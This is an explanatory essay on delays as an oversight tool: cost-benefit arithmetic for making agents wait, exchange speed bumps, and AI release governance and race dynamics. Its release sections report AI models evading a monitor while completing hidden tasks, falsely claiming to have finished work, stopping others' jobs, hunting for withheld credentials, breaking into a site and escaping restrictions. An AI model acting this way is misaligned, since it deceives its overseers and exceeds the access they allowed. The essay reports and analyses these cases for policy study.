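Suppose an agent proposes to move a company's customer records to a new database. The move has a 1% chance of corrupting them, which would cost $2 million. Three days of tests would catch the problem 60% of the time, so the expected benefit of testing is 0.01 × 0.6 × $2 million = $12,000. If keeping the old system running costs $100 an hour, the 72-hour wait costs $7,200 and is worthwhile. With the other figures unchanged, it would not be worthwhile if the tests caught less than 36% of problems or if the chance of corruption were below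 0.6%.

A wait that passes this test can still be too long. The discovery rates for the other waits below are also invented.

| Wait | Chance of discovery | Expected benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | $8,000 | $2,400 | $5,600 |
| 3 days | 60% | $12,000 | $7,200 | $4,800 |
| 7 days | 70% | $14,000 | $16,800 | −$2,800 |
| 14 days | 75% | $15,000 | $33,600 | −$18,600 |

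A three-day wait is better than no wait, but a one-day wait is better still, because the second and third days add $4,000 of benefit and $4,800 of cost. In general, waiting another day makes sense only if that day's expected discoveries are worth more than it costs.

Delaying a routine package update has a small expected benefit. If one release in 100,000 is malicious, a compromise costs $2 million and a three-day wait catches 90% of malicious releases, the wait saves an average of $18 per update. Receiving a minor new feature three days late usually costs less than that. But if the update repairs a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of causing the same loss, waiting three days has an expected cost of about $600, so the fix should be installed immediately.

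*D*(*t*) is usually the hardest number to estimate, and it's zero if nobody looks. A company can measure it for its own reviewers by planting harmful proposals in the queue, as it can for an approval gate. The mistakes people find quickly may be the least damaging ones, so *L* should be the average loss from the mistakes that the wait would catch. Using the loss from the worst imaginable disaster would justify almost any delay.

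### Trying the action without its effects

The simplest use of the waiting time is a dry run on an isolated copy of the program. Before an agent updates a package in a billing program, for example, software can install the new version in the copy and record which files it changes and which outside computers it tries to contact. The copy should contain no real passwords. GitGuardian recommends honeytokens, which are fake credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them, and the copy is a good place to put some.

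The test copy has to closely resemble the live system, as the 2026 attacks show. The axios malware ran during installation, but the malicious code in xinference ran when a program loaded the package, so a test that only installed the package would have found nothing. The malicious code in Microsoft's durabletask package ran only on Linux, so a test on a Mac would have missed it. Malware that waits for a certain date will pass any dry run that ends before then.

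Running the new version alongside the live one is often a more informative way to find ordinary mistakes. Both versions receive the same real requests, but only the old one's results take effect. The new billing program can calculate every invoice for three days while customers receive the old program's invoices, and an engineer can look at each difference. If there are no differences in 3,000 invoices, the true rate is probably below 0.1%.

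Testing the new version on the same live requests as the old one requires blocking its real effects, such as emails and payments, or customers will be charged twice. This kind of test also can't show how people would react. For example, an agent can draft thousands of replies to complaints during the wait, but because none are sent, nobody learns whether they would have calmed the customers down.

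Some companies also give the new version to a small share of users or machines first. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* suggests updating 10% of machines on the first day and the rest later, and claims that this does everything a wait does. A gradual release is a good way to find crashes, but the update still takes effect on the first machines, and a single one may hold credentials that give access to the whole network. For an action such as deleting an archive, losing even a small share may be too much.

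### Estimating from past decisions

When a company can't safely try a new way of making decisions, it can sometimes estimate the result from its old records. Suppose an agent pays a random 20% of refund requests at once and passes the other 80% to an employee. A developer wants to know what would happen if it paid 60% at once.

Call the old way of choosing μ and the new one π. For each past request *i*, the log contains the circumstances *xᵢ*, the action *aᵢ*, and the resulting cost *rᵢ*. The estimated average cost under the new method is

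V = (1/*n*) Σ [π(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*) / μ(*aᵢ*|*xᵢ*)] · *rᵢ*,

where π(*a*|*x*) and μ(*a*|*x*) are the chances of choosing action *a* in circumstances *x*. The fraction gives more weight to actions that the new method would take more often. It works because the old agent takes action *a* with probability μ, so on average each action contributes μ · (π/μ) · cost = π · cost, which is its contribution under the new method.

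Imagine a log of 1,000 requests, in which immediate payments cost $12 each on average (including fraud) and requests passed to employees cost $5.

| Action | Times in the log | Average cost | Weight | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | 200 | $12 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | $7.20 |
| Pass to an employee | 800 | $5 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | $2.00 |

Without making any extra payments, the developer has learned that the new method would cost about $9.20 per request, compared with $6.40 now.

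The method fails for actions the old agent never took. Suppose the new agent would pay 30% of requests at once, pass on 40%, and close the customer's account in the remaining 30%. The old agent never closed an account, so μ is zero for that action and the log contains no examples to reweight. The formula therefore includes only the other two actions and gives 0.3 × $12 + 0.4 × $5 = $5.60. This is lower than $6.40 only because the estimate counts every closed account as costing nothing.

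A developer can catch this error by checking the weights, which should average about 1. Here they average 0.7 because 30% of the new agent's decisions are missing from the log. Adjusting the formula cannot supply the missing costs. The developer would have to assume that closing an account resembles some action in the log, or find the costs another way.

Rare actions are nearly as hard to evaluate by log reweighting as new ones. If the old agent closed one account in 1,000 and the new one would close 30% of accounts, each past closure gets a weight of 300, and the estimate depends mostly on whether one or two customers happened to complain. The method also needs some randomness in the old agent's choices and an accurate record of their probabilities. If the agent always did the same thing in the same circumstances, its logs contain no information about the alternatives. High-impact actions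 are often both rare and new, so log reweighting is best for frequent, modest decisions such as refunds, and a dry run is usually better for a deletion.

### When to pause an agent

Waiting also has to come at the right point in the work. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that chooses a package and then writes several components and tests that rely on it. If a developer reviews the work only at the end, rejecting the package means redoing much of it, but if the agent stops before it has compared the options, the developer has too little information to choose well.

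They propose "deliberate pacing", which means adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have a real opportunity to oversee it. This includes pausing before important decisions and changing when the agent shows its intermediate results. They base the idea on a review of 20 sources about slowing down software development, twelve of them from outside the academic literature. Most of the sources were written on the assumption that people write the code themselves, so they contain little about how long an agent should wait.

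Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions, and review after the work is finished. They would measure how well developers notice and change an agent's decisions, and how much effort and rework this takes. They report no experimental results yet. A fair comparison will be hard because developers who get more pauses may also spend more time reviewing, and that extra time could explain any improvement in what they catch.

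## Delays on stock exchanges that compete for speed

A company that makes its agents wait may lose customers to a rival whose agents don't. There is some measured evidence on this from two American stock exchanges that deliberately slowed their trading while faster exchanges competed for the same orders. Their delay was only 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). Railway's 48-hour wait for deleting a volume is about 490 million times as long.

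### Why traders pay to be microseconds faster

An exchange's computer usually handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Trading firms called market makers post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. When news changes what a share is worth, the old quotes are briefly wrong, and another firm can profit by "sniping" them, which means trading against them before the market makers cancel them.

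The news is often a price change in another market. When prices of futures on the S&P 500 share index change in Chicago, prices of funds that track the index soon change on New Jersey exchanges. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) found that trading in one such fund rose about thirtyfold when the Chicago price changed, with the increase starting as the news reached New Jersey.

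Suppose shares in a fund are worth $100.00 each. A market maker, Alder, offers to buy 1,000 of them at $99.99 or sell 1,000 at $100.01. The Chicago price then jumps, making the shares worth $100.05.

| Microseconds after the news | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alder and a competitor, Birch, both see the new Chicago price |
| 45 | Birch's order reaches the exchange and buys 1,000 shares at $100.01 |
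| 50 | Alder's cancellation arrives too late |

Birch gains $40 and Alder loses $40. Alder now has a reason to pay for a connection that is six microseconds faster, and Birch will then have a reason to overtake it again. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, which many people also see in the race between AI developers. Each firm has to buy speed to avoid losses, but none gains an advantage when they all buy it.

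The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that the race costs investors money even when all the firms are equally fast. If Alder and four competitors race after every jump, Alder cancels in time only once in five attempts, so it loses an average of $32 per jump. It could instead earn an average of $8 per jump by sniping other firms' quotes. Posting quotes is therefore worthwhile only if Alder makes at least $40 from ordinary customers between jumps. At 1 cent per share, that takes four trades of 1,000 shares. With fewer trades, Alder has to widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for its customers.

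### Speed races on the London Stock Exchange

For years nobody could measure the total cost of these races, because the usual market data leave out failed attempts. Alder's failed cancellation, for example, doesn't change any quote, so it doesn't appear in the public record. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports that the public data from Chicago's main futures exchange still omit failed attempts.

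*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses message records that Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over. The records contain about 2.2 billion messages about shares in the 350 largest listed UK companies, over 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two participants tried almost simultaneously to trade against or cancel quotes for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

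Each of the 100 largest companies' shares had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most commonly beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races cost other traders about 0.0053% of what they traded, or 53p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that the cost of trading would fall by 17% if nobody could snipe. They estimate that about £60 million a year is at stake in UK share trading, and $5 billion a year worldwide.

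The British figures are much more reliable than the global one, which extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mostly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) found an average of 68 sniping opportunities per share per day in 120 US shares from 2010 to 2023. It inferred these from price movements without seeing failed messages, so the figure isn't directly comparable with London's 537.

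### Replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed ending the race for speed by changing how exchanges match orders. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand.

Birch's five-microsecond lead would then matter only if its order arrived just before an auction closed and Alder's cancellation arrived just after. With an auction every 100,000 microseconds, this would happen about once in 20,000 jumps. Even then, several firms would bid for Alder's 1,000 shares in the same auction and push the price up to about $100.05, so Alder would receive roughly what the shares were worth.

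One objection is that investors would have to wait without knowing the price they would get. Even a tenth of a second matters to a firm that is buying a fund and selling its component shares at the same moment, though not to someone saving for retirement. Prices elsewhere could also move before the auction closed.

A more serious problem is that if only one exchange switches to auctions, it still has to compete with continuous exchanges, where customers can trade immediately. Cboe, an exchange company, runs periodic auctions on one of its exchanges, but only 18 firms traded in them in June 2026, according to Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026). Exchanges also sell fast data feeds and space near their computers to the firms in the race, so they have a financial reason to keep it going. The possible 17% saving is large for a pension fund that trades billions, but most households would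 hardly notice it.

### What IEX's delay does

IEX, a US exchange that opened in 2016, kept continuous trading but added a 350-microsecond delay by sending incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre. The delay also applies to confirmations and other outgoing messages, according to the National Law Review.

The coil wouldn't have helped Alder, because it delays cancellations and orders to buy equally. A delay only on orders to buy would have saved Alder's $40.

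| Design | Birch's order takes effect | Alder's cancellation takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 45 microseconds | 50 microseconds | Birch buys at the old price |
| 350 microseconds for both | 395 microseconds | 400 microseconds | Birch buys at the old price |
| 350 microseconds for Birch's order only | 395 microseconds | 50 microseconds | Alder cancels in time |

But the last design also lets market makers back out of trades with ordinary investors. If a pension fund bought shares on several exchanges at once, Alder could see the first purchases and withdraw its offer while the fund's order was still delayed, so the fund would not get the price it had seen.

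IEX's delay mainly protects hidden orders whose price IEX adjusts automatically. Suppose an investor places a hidden order to sell 1,000 shares at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices in the country, which are $99.99 and $100.01. Those prices then rise to $100.04 and $100.06 on other exchanges. Birch tries to buy the shares at the old midpoint of $100.00, but its order is delayed by passing through the coil. IEX updates the hidden order without that delay, so the price is already $100.05 when Birch's order arrives, and the investor is $50 better off than if the shares had sold at the old price.

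IEX delays all of its customers' messages equally but does not delay its own price updates. Critics of IEX's application argued that this would encourage investors to hide their orders, which gives everyone else less information about prices.

### How regulators came to approve it

US exchanges generally may not execute a trade at a worse price than the best "automated" quote on another exchange. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said a quote with any intentional delay didn't count as automated. Under that reading, other exchanges could have ignored IEX's prices, and IEX would have had trouble attracting orders.

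IEX applied to become an exchange in August 2015. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016), IEX amended the application five times and the SEC received 474 comments. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) objected that IEX's own service for sending orders to other exchanges would avoid the delay that competing brokers faced. IEX redesigned the service so that it would face the same 350-microsecond delay.

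The SEC approved IEX in June 2016 and changed its reading of the 2005 rule. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS* (2016) allows an exchange to add a delay too short to impair fair and efficient access to its quotes. The SEC reasoned that the rule had already tolerated unintentional delays of up to a second and had been written without microsecond trading in mind. Citadel (2016), a trading company, opposed the change.

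### NYSE American adopts the delay and drops it

NYSE had opposed IEX's delay, but on 24 July 2017 it introduced its own 350-microsecond delay on its smaller exchange, NYSE American. Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017) described this as a response to IEX. Richard Repetto, an analyst quoted in Markets Media's *Exchange Speed Bumps* (2017), had expected other exchanges to follow.

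In November 2019, NYSE (2019) announced that it would remove the delay on 18 November. It published these figures for trading in the companies listed on NYSE American.

| | First half of 2017, before the delay | August 2017 to October 2019, with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE American's share of trading | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Average gap between buying and selling prices | 2.08% | 2.92% |
| Average number of shares quoted at the best price | 2,762 | 1,197 |

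The exchange gave its reasons in a filing, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019). The delay hadn't led any company to show interest in listing there, and traders hadn't sent the exchange more orders.

The figures are weak evidence that the delay made trading worse. In 2017 NYSE American also replaced floor trading, which involved human market makers, with a fully electronic system and withdrew several order types. Any of these changes could have widened the price gap. NYSE planned to bring the human market makers back after removing the delay, so either change could explain a later recovery.

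The market shares are more informative. A fall from 12.1% to 11.5% is small, especially as several things changed at once. The delay evidently neither drove many customers away nor brought in new ones, and NYSE could offer faster trading on its other exchanges.

### Whether a delay survives competition

NYSE American's reversal suggests that a delay adopted by one competitor survives only if it attracts customers. IEX has kept its delay and grown. It reports that it handled 4.3% of all US share trading and 8.6% of trading on exchanges in the third quarter of 2026. Its president had put its share of exchange trading at 6% in Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025).

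However, the delay has been the same since 2016, so it can't explain the recent growth by itself. *IEX Grows Displayed Market Share* (Basar, 2025) reported that IEX had tripled its share of trading in openly displayed orders since June 2024, after introducing new prices. IEX even discounts hidden orders, which its delay was designed to protect, charging $0.0001 a share for some additional hidden trading instead of the usual $0.0010 (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2026). An exchange can apparently keep a delay if customers like the service as a whole, even if many of them would choose it without the delay.

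IEX also depends on a rule that makes other exchanges respect its quotes. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes to abolish it. Brokers would still have to seek the best deal for their customers, but an exchange could ignore a better price at IEX. If IEX kept its market share without the rule, that would be better evidence that customers want what it offers.

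The second half of the inference, that a delay imposed on everyone leaves their order unchanged, follows from arithmetic. If one message arrives at *t*₁ and another later at *t*₂, adding the same delay *d* to both gives *t*₁ + *d* < *t*₂ + *d*, so the first message still comes first. A fast firm therefore keeps its full lead under a common rule, and every firm has the same reason as before to buy more speed.

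This holds only if the delay is almost exactly the same for everyone. In about 4% of the London races, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's, but random variation inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. If each message's delay varied at random by up to 10 microseconds, the later of two messages sent 5 microseconds apart would overtake the earlier message one time in eight.

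A delay that applies to everyone must also cover the places where customers could trade instead of on exchanges. Exchanges handled only 51.2% of US share trading in June 2026, according to Cboe, and most of the rest takes place on private trading systems or directly with dealers. Traders could legally avoid a delay imposed only on exchanges by using these alternatives.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

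IEX's delay of 350 microseconds helps because the exchange's computer needs only a moment to update a price. The delay is too short for anyone to examine an order, so it isn't a cool-down. When a company delays a deletion requested by an AI agent, a person or a test has to find the mistake, which can take days and cost far more than a trader loses by waiting at IEX.

Exchange delays are also easy to make uniform, since every order can pass through the same coil of cable. Among AI agents, the same two-day wait could be trivial for one that deletes old archives but make one that handles urgent refunds useless. An equal delay wouldn't change which of two AI companies' agents was faster, but it would cost one company more than the other.

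Finally, an exchange can hardly cheat on its delay unnoticed, because traders can time their own messages, and NYSE American's rules required it to monitor the delay and file a rule change with the SEC before altering its length. But an outsider usually can't tell whether a company's AI agent waited two days before acting, or whether an administrator switched off the wait for an important customer.

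## Waiting periods and sign-off before releasing AI models

Putting a new AI model into use is itself a high-impact action. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo attacks already carried out with the model. If it has published the model's files, it can't recall them. The risk begins before the public release, when the developer's own staff start using the model as an agent with access to internal systems. Developers compete on speed, so a company that delays a release when its rivals don't may lose customers.

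### Who approves a release

Of the large developers, Anthropic comes closest to dual authorisation. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff write a Risk Report on how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, both review the report and decide whether to go ahead. The policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, and it doesn't require the officer to be independent of the chief executive.

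This approval is only loosely tied to any one release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model, though it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. For decisions between reports, the policy explicitly mentions only the officer's approval.

If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. This adds approvers where commercial pressure is probably greatest. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the case relies heavily on that risk. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they can avoid the extra approvals by saying it doesn't, much as an agent could avoid review by classifying a deletion it plans to make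 as routine.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate makes every final decision on release. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, but company leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. The framework denies the group any power to "filibuster". It also calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, so reconfiguring a security system may require more approvals than releasing a model.

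OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. Before the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) stated that a board committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. This works like a veto window with no minimum length, because the release goes ahead unless the board acts in time. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

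The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* left "the appropriate corporate governance body" to decide whether to release a model that had reached a danger threshold. It didn't require two named officers to agree. None of the three companies' documents sets a minimum time between finishing a model and releasing it.

Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports why it considers the risks justified, and OpenAI promises in its framework to publish its reasoning for major releases. Both companies may redact the public versions. Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. It requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that could automate most AI research or greatly speed it up. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but the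 policy doesn't require the company to wait for their comments.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed a minimum wait on the internal use of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in 2026. Previously, staff could use a new model in agentic tools as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. According to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of these tools for 24 hours. The model's abilities had risen so sharply that Anthropic worried it might act against the company from inside the company's own systems.

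During the wait, a small group ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. An automated auditor tested how the model behaved in staged situations. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The group also replayed a week of real staff requests under monitoring. It then combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block.

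The group found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys, but it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden tasks without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes claimed to have finished steps it hadn't done.

The review did not find the behaviour that later worried Anthropic most, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Other early versions searched computer memory for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions.

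Anthropic gives several reasons for the misses. Its automated auditor struggled to imitate very long working sessions, the worst behaviour was rare, and a small test group couldn't reproduce the variety of real use. The 24-hour limit also encouraged testers to focus on obvious failures.

The rarity of the problem alone would have made a one-day review too short. Anthropic later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's responses. Suppose a problem appears in 1 in 10,000 sessions and testers can run 2,000 realistic sessions a day. Their chance of seeing it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%, after one day and about 95% after 15 days. If the whole company then runs 100,000 sessions a day, it can expect about ten cases on the first day. Monitored use would therefore find the problem much faster than the review, but the model would already have access to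 real systems.

Anthropic still considered the review worthwhile and planned to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests in realistic tools. But the July policy doesn't require the review, so the company could drop it without changing any published rule.

### Why two developers may both release early

A review of internal use mainly protects the company that does it. Waiting before a public release is harder to sustain, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose two developers, Heron and Kestrel, each have a finished model that needs another month of testing. If they release at the same time, each earns $50 million. If only one releases early, it takes $30 million of sales from the other. Each early release also costs each developer an expected $20 million through accidents, attacks and lost public trust.

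The table shows what each would earn, in millions of dollars, with Heron's figure first.

| | Kestrel waits | Kestrel releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Heron waits | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Heron releases early | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If Kestrel waits, Heron earns $60 million by releasing early and $50 million by waiting. If Kestrel releases early, Heron earns $10 million by also releasing early and nothing by waiting. Heron is $10 million better off releasing early whatever Kestrel does, and the same is true for Kestrel. Both therefore release early and earn $10 million each, although each would earn $50 million if both waited. The dilemma arises whenever releasing early harms the developer itself by less than the $30 million it gains in sales.

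A binding rule can solve this if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the $10 million advantage. If a regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed $40 million. Neither developer loses its place, as with a delay that applies equally to every trader, but both developers use the time to test.

If a third developer, Osprey, isn't covered by the rule and releases early, it takes $15 million of sales from each of the other two. Whether those two should keep waiting depends on whether their own early releases would do additional harm.

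| | Heron and Kestrel each earn by waiting | They each earn by also releasing early |
|---|---|---|
| Every early release adds harm | 15 | −10 |
| Only the first early release does harm | 15 | 30 |

If each release adds a new danger, the waiting rule is still worth keeping even though Osprey's model is already available. But if attackers can already do everything they want with that model, the other two companies lose $15 million each by waiting and make nobody safer. Companies disagree about release rules largely because they disagree about which of these situations they are in.

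Making a developer that releases early pay for more of the harm also changes the result. One early release does $40 million of harm to the two developers combined. If Heron releases alone and has to bear all of that harm, it earns only $40 million, less than the $50 million from waiting. Waiting becomes the better choice once the developer that releases early bears more than three-quarters of the harm.

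The table leaves out harm to the public. If each early release also did $500 million of expected harm to outsiders, liability for just over 2% of that harm would outweigh the $10 million advantage. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster whose damages would far exceed the company's assets.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* ("enmity")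 is how much a team minds losing.

When there are two teams and both know the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, the leader's safest choice follows from a short calculation. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. It then gets about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind. Overtaking pays if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

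The leader therefore can't take more precautions than Δ/*e* without losing the race. With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1, it chooses a precaution level of *s* = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the teams mind losing less and *e* is 0.4, the chance falls to 50%. Two equally capable teams take no precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This matters for proposals to make AI companies more open, because competitors might hurry if a company publishes how close it is to a breakthrough. Publishing how long it tested a model could instead reassure them.

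The model assumes one race with one winner, whose precautions alone decide whether there is a disaster. It also assumes that the disaster is equally bad for everyone and that the teams can't make enforceable agreements. Real developers sell a series of AI models, and some failures hurt one company much more than the rest.

### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Several events fit the simple two-developer table. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, when they had previously had several months. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient testing, including automated tests. Pressure to release and more efficient testing could both explain the change, since a company under pressure has a good reason to make tests faster.

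The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, but the clause is narrower than that suggests. OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, judge that weaker safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

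That last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. If safeguards could be scored, a company at 90 could drop to 61 when its competitor was at 60, but the competitor couldn't use the clause to go below 60. The least careful developer's safeguards would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. It removed that commitment because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued. The July policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic dropped the commitment because it expected competitors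 to be careless, before any of them had forced the choice.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with two narrower commitments to delay. Both apply to models that could automate most AI research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if its safeguards are weaker than those of the relevant competitors and all of those competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause in other cases.

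Waiting only if others are careful can work when the same companies meet repeatedly. Suppose Heron and Kestrel face the choice in the table for one model after another, and each waits until the other breaks the pattern, after which both always release early. If δ is the chance of another round, continuing to wait is worth 50/(1 − δ). Breaking the pattern brings 60 once and 10 in every later round. Waiting is at least as good if

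50/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 10δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.2. A 20% chance of another round is therefore enough. But a company that expects the next model to win the whole race, as in Armstrong's model, may put that chance close to zero. The companies also have to know whether their competitors waited, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 contradict the simple table, in which nobody ever waits alone. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed the release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training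 run. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

Anthropic didn't follow. Days earlier it had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios pointed out that neither company was actually stopping.

The version in which the hasty developer suffers the harm explains OpenAI's decision better. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so OpenAI knew that its training could cause an incident for which people would hold it responsible. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. OpenAI's existing framework also required stronger safeguards during development of a model with critical abilities.

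The pause didn't keep Astra off the market for long, but OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. Under the new procedure, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*, and AFP reported that it began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

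OpenAI's decisions in September are stronger evidence against the table. After an agent got around internet restrictions during training, OpenAI said it would pause other work that let its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. A company that gives up a planned release loses sales as well as research time. But any company would shelve a product it expected to fail, so this doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model that was dangerous only to outsiders.

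The companies also asked for a way to slow down together, which the table suggests they need. According to Axios, all the leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own and that OpenAI had promised to match it. An evaluator inside both companies could help each find out whether the other has waited.

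Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. Her approach suits testing better, because a day was too short for Mythos Preview but a month could be excessive for a minor update. However, the developer would usually decide when it had met the standard, and would be under pressure to decide quickly. A fixed minimum is cruder, but outsiders can check it much more easily.

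### What laws and voluntary accords require

No US federal law makes a developer wait before releasing a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process, described in WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers can ask the government to test whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give officials access to it for up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

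Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could take part and give officials much less time. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government decides which models qualify by testing their hacking abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The order also states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or approval before release, so it gives officials no power to stop a model they find to be dangerous. One law-firm commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, since refusing could damage a company's reputation and attract scrutiny.

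The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, already has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for security risks before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers oversight within the companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and enforces corrections. The accord has no formal enforcement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

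On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, by which time minimum standards for internal controls should also be in place. The auditor will check whether the controls work, but releases don't need its approval.

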